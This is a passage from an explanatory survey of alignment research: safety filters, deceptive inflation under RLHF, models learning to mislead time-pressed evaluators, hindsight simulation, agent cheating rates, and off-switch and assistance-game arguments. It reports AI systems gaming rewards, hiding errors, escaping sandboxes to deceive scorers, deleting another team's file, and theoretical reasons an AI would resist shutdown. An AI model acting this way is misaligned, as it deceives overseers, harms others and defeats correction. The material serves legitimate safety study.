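The coach adjusts λ from moment to moment, sometimes lowering it so that the learner can make a useful mistake. It models the learner as noisy-rational, with a β that rises with skill, and it models how its own help affects that skill. It aims to maximize how well the learner would fly without its help. A coach trained to please learners in the moment might help too much, since learners are happy to rely on it for a better lap.

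In a study with 33 people, the coach cut lap times by an average of 27.9% after 40 minutes of training, compared with 11.3% and 6.2% for two other coaching methods. This influence on people is lasting and benefits them. But learners and designers agreed from the start that faster laps were better, and there is no such agreement about Alice's diet.

### Safety as a property of the loop

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, argue that developers cannot judge whether an AI system is safe by looking at its outputs one at a time, because the consequences depend on how people respond, how the system responds to them, and so on. Engineers who design safety systems for cars and aircraft already think this way. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop. If stationary traffic is 80 metres ahead, the car is still safe. After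 another second at the same speed, it has hit nothing, but it is 50 metres from the traffic and too close to stop in time.

Their equivalent example for a chatbot is a child asking it for help preparing food. An answer that tells the child to put a bowl in the microwave contains nothing offensive or false, but the child may pick a metal bowl and start a fire. A safe answer specifies a microwave-safe bowl.

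Bajcsy and Fisac separate what people value from what they need. Values go into the objective, where a system can trade one against another. Needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are constraints the system must always satisfy. A system that maximised average approval might accept a small risk of fire to give the shorter answers most people prefer. A safety constraint would rule out that trade, however convenient the shorter answers were.

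To apply this, the designer needs a function ℓ(z) that measures how far the situation z is from a failure, with negative values for failures. The safety of a starting point is then

V(z₀) = max over the AI's policies of [min over plausible human behaviour of (min over time of ℓ(z_t))]

If V is zero or more, the AI can avoid failure whatever the person plausibly does. Bajcsy and Fisac propose a safety filter based on this idea. Before the AI acts, a monitor checks whether a cautious fallback policy could still prevent failure afterwards. If it couldn't, the filter replaces the action. They prove that if the starting point is safe and the monitor is accurate, the filtered system never enters a state classified as a failure, as long as people stay within the assumed range of behaviour.

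How cautious the car is depends on that range. Sadigh's first car planned for the driver's single best response, while the filter plans for the worst plausible one. If the driver in the first table might not brake, the filter stops the car from merging ahead, and the car is too cautious again. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that pessimistic assumptions have often had this effect, and they hope that models trained on large amounts of human behaviour will give more realistic limits. They also think a filter that considers every plausible response, without estimating which is most likely, would be harder to exploit for manipulation. But they warn that other people could use better models of the loop to manipulate users.

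### Failure in a conversation

A car's state consists mainly of positions and speeds, and everyone agrees that a collision is a failure. A chatbot has no agreed list of what belongs in its state, and many of the harms it might cause are gradual or disputed. Even the microwave example is less clear than the traffic jam, because whether "take a bowl" is already unsafe depends on whether the child will read another message before turning on the microwave.

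Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using the AI's internal representation of the conversation as its state. Definitions of failure could come from designers' rules, common sense, users' feedback and what the system infers about a particular person. They offer an early sign that this might work. When they showed GPT-4 a conversation in which an AI had told a child to make popcorn in a covered bowl, it identified the risk that the bowl might not be microwave-safe.

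They partly accept the objection. When they wrote, engineers had built safety filters only for physical systems. They expect that, for the foreseeable future, systems based on generative AI will have only statistical assurances, which do not rule out rare disasters. They also note that a chatbot may be unable to detect the psychological effect of a racist remark.

A related limit is that their proof covers only the failures the AI recognises. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models space to reason privately, the models tended to justify whatever behaviour training had rewarded. A filter that relied on similarly distorted judgement could let through the manipulation it was supposed to prevent. Separating needs from values works well for the metal bowl, because nobody wants a fire. It helps less with Bob, who would have called his conversion a failure before it happened but would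 object to the filter afterwards.

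## The robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball

A simulated robot hand once won approval because of where the camera was, whereas the chatbots in the last section won it by influencing the people who rated them. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training the hand to grasp a ball by asking people which of two short videos looked closer to success. The hand learned to sit between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to grasp the ball. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which reported the case, describes this as a policy that tricks the evaluators. The hand needed no information about the evaluators to do this, because it tried many movements and people preferred the videos of this one.

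### Learning from two-second clips

The training method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). It is an early form of RLHF for tasks that people can recognise but can't easily demonstrate or define, such as a backflip. OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, and the backflip it produced was less elegant than the one a person taught in under an hour with about 900 judgements.

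Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, at first randomly, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that a neural network predicts. The system picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of this behaviour, and a person says which is better, calls them equal or declines to compare them. The network adjusts its predictions to fit all the answers so far, using the Bradley–Terry formula with the predicted rewards added up over each clip.

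Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is far better. A typical comparison took three to five seconds, and people judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

People keep judging new clips because the agent's behaviour keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues found that this prevents the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. For example, if the network wrongly gives a high reward to a waving hand, the agent starts waving, people reject those clips, and their judgments train the network to lower the reward.

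This safeguard could not help with the ball, because a real grasp and a false one looked the same on camera. Someone who can't tell them apart will pick each about half the time, so the network learns to reward both equally. The agent then settles on the easier one, which is moving the hand in front of the ball rather than closing its fingers around it. More comparisons from the same camera would not have corrected the mistake.

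OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera at the side would also have shown the gap, and a touch sensor in the fingers would have registered no contact. These remedies work because people agree on what a grasp is, and the evaluators only needed to know whether the hand was touching the ball.

### What people can check

It would be easy to conclude that robotics is a special case. A robot's work has results out in the world, where a better sensor can settle any doubt, while nobody can point a camera at good advice. Methods that succeed with robots might then fail with chatbots simply because the feedback is worse. People do find some outcomes much harder to check than others, but the hard ones are not all outside robotics:

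| | Fairly easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and cars | Whether a hand is holding a ball | Whether a passenger felt at ease, or a merge was courteous |
| Software and chatbots | Whether a formal proof is valid, or a program passes its tests | Whether advice was good, or a research plan is sound |

A car's sensors record how hard it brakes but not whether the passenger was frightened, and whether a merge was courteous depends partly on how much the other driver minded. By contrast, a proof-checking program accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones, which is a better check than any camera provides.

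Several of the robot results in earlier sections depended on a visible outcome. Volunteers pushed Bobu and colleagues' robot arm because they could see that the cup was too high or at the wrong angle. If the fault had been invisible, they would have had no reason to push, and the robot would have learned nothing about it. The experimenters could measure regret only because they had chosen the correct movement in advance. In the work on the house of cards, the robot needed to see the outcome, since it could learn from an intact vase only if it could tell that the vase was intact. The driving experiments measured speed and lane position, which a simulator records exactly.

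The results on biases and misspecified human models depend much less on what anyone can see, because most of them are proofs or simulations in which the researchers set the true reward. But the usual human model assumes that a person's choice between two outcomes reflects what really happened, and the people judging the hand chose between pictures of the outcomes.

### Judging from part of the picture

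Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens to RLHF without that assumption. Dragan is a co-author. In their model, a person sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest and then compares how good they expect each outcome to be. Write s for everything that happened, o(s) for the part the person sees and G(s) for the true total reward. Standard RLHF treats the person's choices as if they were about s, so it learns this instead of G:

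G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) · G(s′)

B(s′ | o(s)) is the probability the person assigns to s′ after seeing o(s), and the sum covers everything that could have happened. G_obs therefore measures how good the AI's work looks, and training the AI to maximize it produces work that looks as good as possible.

One of the paper's examples is about an AI assistant that installs software. Suppose, in a simplified version with illustrative numbers, that an installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 6 points to the user, a failure −2 and not trying 0. A failure prints an error message but a success prints nothing, so a user who finds an empty log can't tell whether the program is installed or the assistant never tried. The assistant can also turn on detailed logging so the user can confirm that an installation succeeded, but reading the detailed log takes a point off the user's total.

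| What the assistant does | True average reward | How it looks to a trusting user | How it looks to a suspicious user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs with the normal log | 2 | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Installs with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.4 | 0.6 |

The trusting user thinks an empty log means success 90% of the time, so they value it at 5.4 points (0.9 × 6). RLHF on their feedback would train the assistant to do nothing. The suspicious user thinks an empty log means success only 10% of the time, so they value it at 0.6. RLHF on their feedback would train the assistant to produce the detailed log, although the user would be better off without it.

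Lang and colleagues call these failures deceptive inflation and overjustification, and define both by comparison with the best policy, which here is to install with the normal log. A policy shows deceptive inflation if people overestimate its results more, on average, than they do the best policy's, and it looks better to them. It shows overjustification if people underestimate its results less than they do the best policy's, but its results are worse. Doing nothing when the user is trusting meets both definitions, because that user slightly underestimates the normal installation. Another example of overjustification is a doctoral student who spends a weekly meeting proving how hard they have worked, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

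Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same observations, one or both failures must occur whenever standard RLHF prefers a worse policy to the truly best one. If people knew exactly how the AI behaves, they could give correct feedback on average even without seeing anything, and the gap between G and G_obs would disappear. In practice, people don't know exactly how the AI behaves.

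The robot hand is a case of deceptive inflation. So is Dragan's example of an assistant that hacks a full restaurant's booking system, since the user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up. The equivalent of a touch sensor would be a complete record of what the assistant did. But the touch sensor only had to register contact, while someone reading the record would have to look for every method the user might object to. In a second version of the example, instead of admitting that the restaurant is full, the assistant persuades the user that they would rather eat somewhere else. A record of its actions would add little here, because the user has already read everything the assistant said to persuade them.

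If the learner has an accurate model of what people believe when they see each log, it can sometimes infer the true reward. This works in the silent installer example because the total reward has to be a sum of rewards for individual states, and only one reward function of that form fits the user's feedback, apart from a constant.

In another example from the paper, the assistant can suppress error messages, and a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant has done so. The learner can then infer only an average value for the two kinds of success from the user's feedback. Even a learner with a perfect model of the user's beliefs could conclude that the user likes suppressed errors, and train the assistant to hide its failures.

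Lang and colleagues tested both examples with simulated users, in four settings. Standard RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the user's beliefs found it in three settings, once by luck. Lang and colleagues also proved that, when the feedback is enough to determine the reward, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred reward. Like Hong and colleagues' hopeful result about human models, this one has the weakness that somebody has to supply a roughly correct account, in this case of what people believe. That is difficult because beliefs differ between people, and nobody has a belief about the complete state of a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what people expect about the features they care about.

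### Judging in a few minutes

People also miss mistakes that are in plain view. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), the evaluators had all the information they needed but only a few minutes to use it.

In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, and argued for its choice. An evaluator who could read the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. The evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues recruited 35 experienced readers and ten students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct decisions. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

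Wen and colleagues tried two reward models for the questions. One learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models' answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model being trained for passing the two easiest of each problem's official tests. They chose this because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests they wrote themselves.

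| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct after training. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Carelessness does not explain this, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on programs afterwards.

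RLHF had made the mistakes harder to find. The models already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical, and their arguments often contradicted themselves. Training made the evidence more convincing and the arguments more consistent. It also made the programs harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, RLHF lowered the pass rate on the official tests from 58.3% to 26.8%, yet the new program passed every test the evaluator wrote.

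Both tasks had an answer key, and Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on it. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers fooled people far less often. This suggests the problem came from the approximate reward, not reinforcement learning itself. Developers also need to use a reliable check in training, not just have one. For example, the official tests could show which programs worked, but a model trained on only the two easiest tests learned to satisfy people who wrote easy tests.

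The models in this study had about seven billion parameters and are now old. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more skilled evaluators would have been harder to fool. They also tried a detection method that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

### Judging after the outcome is known

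Advice is hard to rate immediately because its results have not happened yet. Fisac's group at Princeton therefore proposed showing evaluators simulated results first. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a shopper talks to a chatbot and decides what to buy. A language model then simulates what happens next, such as the shopper discovering that the new television lacks the resolution they wanted. The evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this outcome.

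An immediate rating depends on how well the evaluator expects the purchase to turn out, and the chatbot can raise that expectation by exaggerating. The simulated outcome depends on what the shopper bought, so the chatbot can't improve it by sounding more optimistic, although a poor simulation may still reward bad advice.

Liang and colleagues tested this in an imaginary shop. The shopper could buy one of three products or nothing, and had to ask the chatbot about features they couldn't see. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so someone who spent $500 when $400 would have been enough scored 0.8. During training, a larger language model played the shoppers and the evaluators. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction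 rose while the shoppers' true score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions were 8K when neither was. A chatbot trained on hindsight ratings told the shopper that no television in the shop had 8K resolution.

They then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
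| Satisfaction after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots. Yet people who used the one trained on immediate ratings would, on average, have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight training also helped outside shopping. On a general benchmark of trustworthiness, the model's average score for avoiding false statements rose from 0.44 to 0.50 after hindsight training, but fell to 0.43 after training on immediate ratings.

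The future was easy to simulate in the shop, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when advice has long and complicated consequences, as career advice does. Hindsight also doesn't reveal every kind of harm. The user in Dragan's example would have a pleasant dinner and might rate the assistant even more highly afterwards. The simulation would miss the harm unless it included the people who lost their reservation. If the AI had changed what someone wanted, that person might also be sincerely satisfied.

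### Cheating on tasks with clear checks

Reward hacking happens even on tasks that a computer can check, so fallible human judgement is not the only problem. For example, a robot hand rewarded through a touch sensor might learn to press its fingers against the table.

The latest models differ widely in how often they do such things. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports other results from the tracker, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

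Faisal describes a run in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Free space is easy to measure, and the agent did create some, but the measure left out the other team, just as Alice's reward function in the earlier example left out lava.

Other checks confirm that an agent has the right answer but not how it got there. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) hides a string of characters in a simulated computer system and tests whether a model can break in and find it within set rules. A model that submits the right string may instead have looked up the solution online or attacked the testing software. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat.

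One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems. This did no damage but set off a security alert. Faisal describes a more serious case from July 2026, in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

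AISI found no clear link between how capable a model is and how often it tries to cheat, and concluded that training methods have a large effect. Gray Swan's figures fit this, since two recent Google models scored 8.0% and 62.8%. So developers can probably reduce cheating a lot, although a low rate in known scenarios is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in new ones.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a dependable way to find out. The models AISI tested did not consistently admit to cheating, and described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. AISI used a language model to review each run and had people read the transcripts, but Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that both human and AI reviewers can be unreliable. Efroni instead plants shortcuts whose use a program can detect.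 This gives a reliable count for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find one that nobody planted.

Catching a cheat may not stop other agents from copying it. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. With an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one.

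## Assistance games, from small grids to Minecraft and language agents

A person can switch off an agent that cheats or pursues the wrong goal, unless the agent prevents it. An agent that is certain of its objective has a reason to do so, because it can't finish the job once it is off. As Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or turn it off. Some researchers who worked on robot reward inference think an agent would be corrigible if it were uncertain about what people want.

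Their argument uses the assistance game, in which only the person knows the shared reward function at the start. With s for the state, and a_H and a_R for the actions of the human and the robot, the machine tries to maximise

J = E[ Σ γ^t · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ]

The sum runs over the steps t of the game, and γ discounts later rewards. E is the average over everything the machine is unsure of, including θ, which represents what the person wants. RLHF trains the machine to get good feedback, whereas in an assistance game feedback is only evidence about θ, so fooling the person into approving would not raise the machine's score.

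Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the paper that introduced the game as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, explained on the podcast AXRP how it differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose a robot watches someone wash their face and get a coffee, infers their reward function and adopts it. The robot would then wash its own face and try to drink coffee. A robot playing an assistance game would instead have the coffee ready when the person finished washing. In this game, the person also has a reason to act informatively, as the cooks and teachers in an earlier section did.

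### A reason to keep the off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question of shutdown to a single decision. A robot is considering an action and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person; announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0. The robot aims to get the best result for the person.

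Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth −2 on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20). If the robot defers to a person who never errs, the action goes ahead only when it is good, so deferring is worth 6 on average. If the person makes the wrong decision 30% of the time, deferring is worth 1.8, which is still better than acting at once or not acting at all (worth 0).

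| Robot's belief that the action is good | Act at once | Switch itself off | Defer to a person who never errs | Defer to a person who errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 6.35 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot never does worse by deferring to a person who never errs, and does strictly better when it is unsure whether its action would be good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information it lacks, which it can use only if it leaves the off switch alone.

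This works because the person's decision depends on what the action is worth. If lightning controlled the switch instead of the person, with a 50% chance of hitting it, waiting would be worth −1 at 60% confidence, half the value of acting, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

The second row of the table shows the result's main weakness, which is that the robot stops deferring to a fallible person when it is confident enough. At 95% confidence, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 6.35, so the robot acts. With these payoffs, it defers only while its confidence is between about 46% and 82%. Sometimes people would want a robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch.

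A fixed error rate is harsh, since people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The noisy-rational model allows for this. With β = 0.1, a person would allow the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time. Deferring would then be worth about 3.4 at 60% confidence and 6.8 at 95%, so the more confident robot would still act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

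gain from deferring = σ² · (average responsiveness) − |μ| · P(correction)

Responsiveness is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises. P(correction) is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty increases the first term, and a strong opinion in either direction increases the second term.

Designers can't solve the problem just by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. In simulations, this made the robot defer more but reduced its value to users, and the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. Removing uncertainty is worse for safety. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that a robot that is certain what a person wants will defer only if that person never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a version where the person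 first sends the robot a message about their preferences.

### What happens when the robot has learned enough

A robot in an assistance game learns during the game, so it may move from the first row of the table to the second. If it does, it no longer needs the person's judgement, even though the person is no more careless than before. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of very capable AI, call this the problem of fully updated deference. They add that a capable machine would foresee this and, even before it had learned anything, might resist being switched off.

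In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. Suppose the robot could also disable the switch, study the person until it knows whether the action is good, and then act only if it is. At 60% confidence, it expects 6 points from this option, compared with 1.8 from deferring to the fallible person. It would therefore choose this option even if studying the person reduced its expected payoff by up to 4.2 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in their conclusion.

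Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* presents MIRI's argument about an AI that is considering three possible goals. In the version retold in Astral Codex Ten's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the AI thinks people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, sees its programmer rush to switch it off, and rules that goal out. Suppose, for illustration, that achieving the right goal scores 10, achieving a wrong one scores 0, and people left to themselves would score 7.

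| What the AI does next | Score it expects |
|---|---|
| Picks one of the two remaining goals | 5 |
| Makes half red paperclips and half yellow staples | 5 |
| Lets people switch it off and pursue what they want | 7 |
| Avoids being switched off, finds out which goal is right and pursues it | 10 |

Without the last row, uncertainty leads the AI to accept being switched off. Arbital considers removing that row by making the AI believe it can't learn the right goal from watching people. But the AI accepts shutdown only because it thinks people's actions depend on which goal is right, so it must also believe it can learn about the goal by watching them.

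If the AI finds the right goal, people lose little by being unable to stop it. The danger is that they want neither paperclips nor staples, so the right goal is not among the AI's hypotheses. The robot arm had this problem when it confidently concluded that the person wanted to protect the laptop. An AI that has learned all it can from the wrong set of hypotheses may treat an attempt to stop it as a mistake. For example, the robot that is 95% sure its action is good may be wrong. If a person who knows the action is harmful reaches for the switch, the robot's confidence falls only to 89%, because it assumes that people err 30% of the time. It still expects to gain 6.7 points by acting, so it will block the switch if it can.

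### Replies to the objection

Astral Codex Ten published an exchange between Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell replied that the example assigns zero probability to all but three goals. He argued that an AI that started with a broad prior should never become certain of something false. If the best goal it could represent gave people 99.9% of what the true goal would, he added, they would probably still be far better off than if they relied on their own efforts.

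Russell also pointed out that gathering information is itself an action, one that could do harm by using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. The AI could skip asking permission only if it were sure that its observations would do no harm.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops learning when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, which may be long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the remaining possibilities. He thinks every learning rule anyone knows how to write down would leave that average far from what people value. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the dispute comes down to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human wants that nobody can correct.

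The results on human models suggest that it could. A broad prior protects against a missing hypothesis, but not against a false assumption about how people plan. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that such an assumption can't be detected from behaviour alone. Hong and colleagues' experiments with slightly wrong human models are more encouraging, though only one number was unknown in each. MIRI's objection therefore defeats the claim that uncertainty makes a machine permanently corrigible, but not the weaker claim that uncertainty gives a machine a reason to accept correction while it can still learn something from people's decisions that it can't easily learn in another way.

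Russell also replied that a method for learning values is progress even if it isn't yet the right one. Someone who has to find the square root of a trillion-digit number is much better off with an algorithm than with a guess. Yudkowsky agreed that a good learning rule would probably be far simpler than a full description of human values. But a machine with a slightly wrong rule would resist having it corrected, just as a machine with a slightly wrong goal would.

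Rohin Shah, who worked on the house of cards at Berkeley, does not think it is always a fault for a machine to refuse to be switched off, just as good parents don't comply when a toddler in a tantrum wishes them dead. Shah also expects that a correctly specified assistant would be very patient about learning. If it had a billion years ahead of it, a thousand years would be only a millionth of that time, so spending them on one question about human values would be worthwhile if the answer had more than a one in a million chance of doubling the value of the future. But Shah accepts that the margin for error may be narrow, because a slightly wrong model of how behaviour reflects what people want could lead to a badly wrong reward, and by then people could not turn the machine off.

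A more basic criticism is that people may not have a reward function to learn. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that assuming they do is a contested value judgement, because some values, such as liberty and equality, may have no common scale. An AI that was uncertain among reward functions could not learn that values lack a common scale, because every hypothesis it considered would put all outcomes on one.

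*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) builds corrigibility into what the agent values instead of deriving it from uncertainty. One component checks whether the agent would still turn off if it waited and a person told it to stop. The paper proves that a small set of such values guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of the off-switch game. The original result was attractive because the robot protected the switch for the person's sake without any separate instruction, and this approach gives that up.

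### When each side knows something different

The person in the original game knows exactly what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) studies what happens when the person and the AI each know something the other doesn't. In its main example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. Only the user knows whether their operating system is old or new, and only the AI knows whether it has written legacy or modern code. All four combinations are equally likely.

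| User's system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, a user with the old system expects to lose a point by running the code and refuses, while a user with the new system expects to gain two and agrees. The average result is 1 point. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because the user can then infer from a request that the code is modern. So even with a perfectly rational user and a shared goal, the best plan has the AI sometimes act without asking.

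An AI that can tell the user everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But Garber and colleagues proved that in some games, giving the AI a wider choice of messages makes it defer less often if it still can't communicate everything. Giving the user more information can have the same effect. In a variant with three system versions, when the user saw only the first digit of the version number, the best plan was for the AI to always ask, and the average result was 1. Showing the user the full number made a better plan possible, with an average result of 1.33, but that plan required the AI to ask about only one of the two kinds of code and to act alone in some cases.

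By definition, these plans give the person the highest score, so bypassing the person is a problem only if the score leaves out something they care about. Garber and colleagues also don't know how common such cases are outside their examples. Still, developers can't assume that an AI that explains itself better will also ask permission more often.

### Building houses in Minecraft

All these games have only a few states, and for years researchers had little success with larger ones. A machine in an assistance game has to plan while uncertain about the goal, and doing this exactly quickly becomes infeasible as games get larger. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, reported the first method that works at scale.

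Their test used a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. A person sees a transparent blueprint of a house and builds it, while an assistant that can't see the blueprint tries to help. The building area is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block, counting air. Each correct placement or removal by either player earns a point, and each incorrect one loses a point. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

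Laidlaw and colleagues first trained the assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant built houses easily when it knew the goal but was almost no help when it didn't. Its score depended partly on what the person did, and even a sensible guess about the blueprint was sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing or breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

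They then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, which made it slightly more active. They warn that this could be dangerous because the reward no longer matches the assistance game. An assistant rewarded only for its own blocks might prevent the person from placing any.

Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. It extends AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which looks ahead by simulating possible moves in a search tree. AlphaZero knows the rules for winning, but an assistant knows neither the score of a move nor what the person will do next. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network with four outputs:

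- the assistant's most promising actions
- the total reward it can expect from here on
- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house
- the person's likely next action

The search tries an action, samples a response from the predicted human actions and scores the result by averaging over the predicted goals. For example, if the network gives a 70% chance that a spot should be brick, placing a brick there is worth 0.4 points on average (0.7 − 0.3). At 40%, placing it would lose 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better by continuing to watch. When the assistant builds the walls too high and the person breaks one of the extra blocks, the network revises its prediction and the assistant removes the rest.

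Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistants on houses that they had not used in training, with a simulated person who had learned to imitate human players:

| Assistant | Share of the house completed | Actions by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| First PPO version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
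| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

### Choosing a model of the builder

An assistant trained with a simulated person may fail with real ones, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. They recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions, half of them alone and half with an experienced player as the assistant. Two of the models ignored these recordings and assumed that people try to maximise the reward. One of the two, trained with PPO, approximates the noisy-rational model. Others imitated the recordings, and the rest combined imitation with planning. The table gives results for four of the models:

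| Human model | Log loss on people's actions when building alone | Share of the house completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based, using PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-based, using AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-based models predicted people badly and built much faster than anyone in the study. This is direct evidence against the usual human model in a task where the true reward is known. The imitation model predicted single actions best but built too slowly because its small errors accumulated. Adding planning made it slightly worse at predicting actions but much more realistic over a whole session. The models that combined imitation and planning also seemed to produce the best assistants, so Laidlaw and colleagues used one of them to train the final assistant.

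Real participants then built the same house several times under different conditions. They needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone (p < 0.05). On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for a third assistant. The third assistant had learned from 10,000 simulated building sessions and then from recordings of the human expert helping, an approach like the one developers use to begin turning a language model into a chatbot. Participants particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections.

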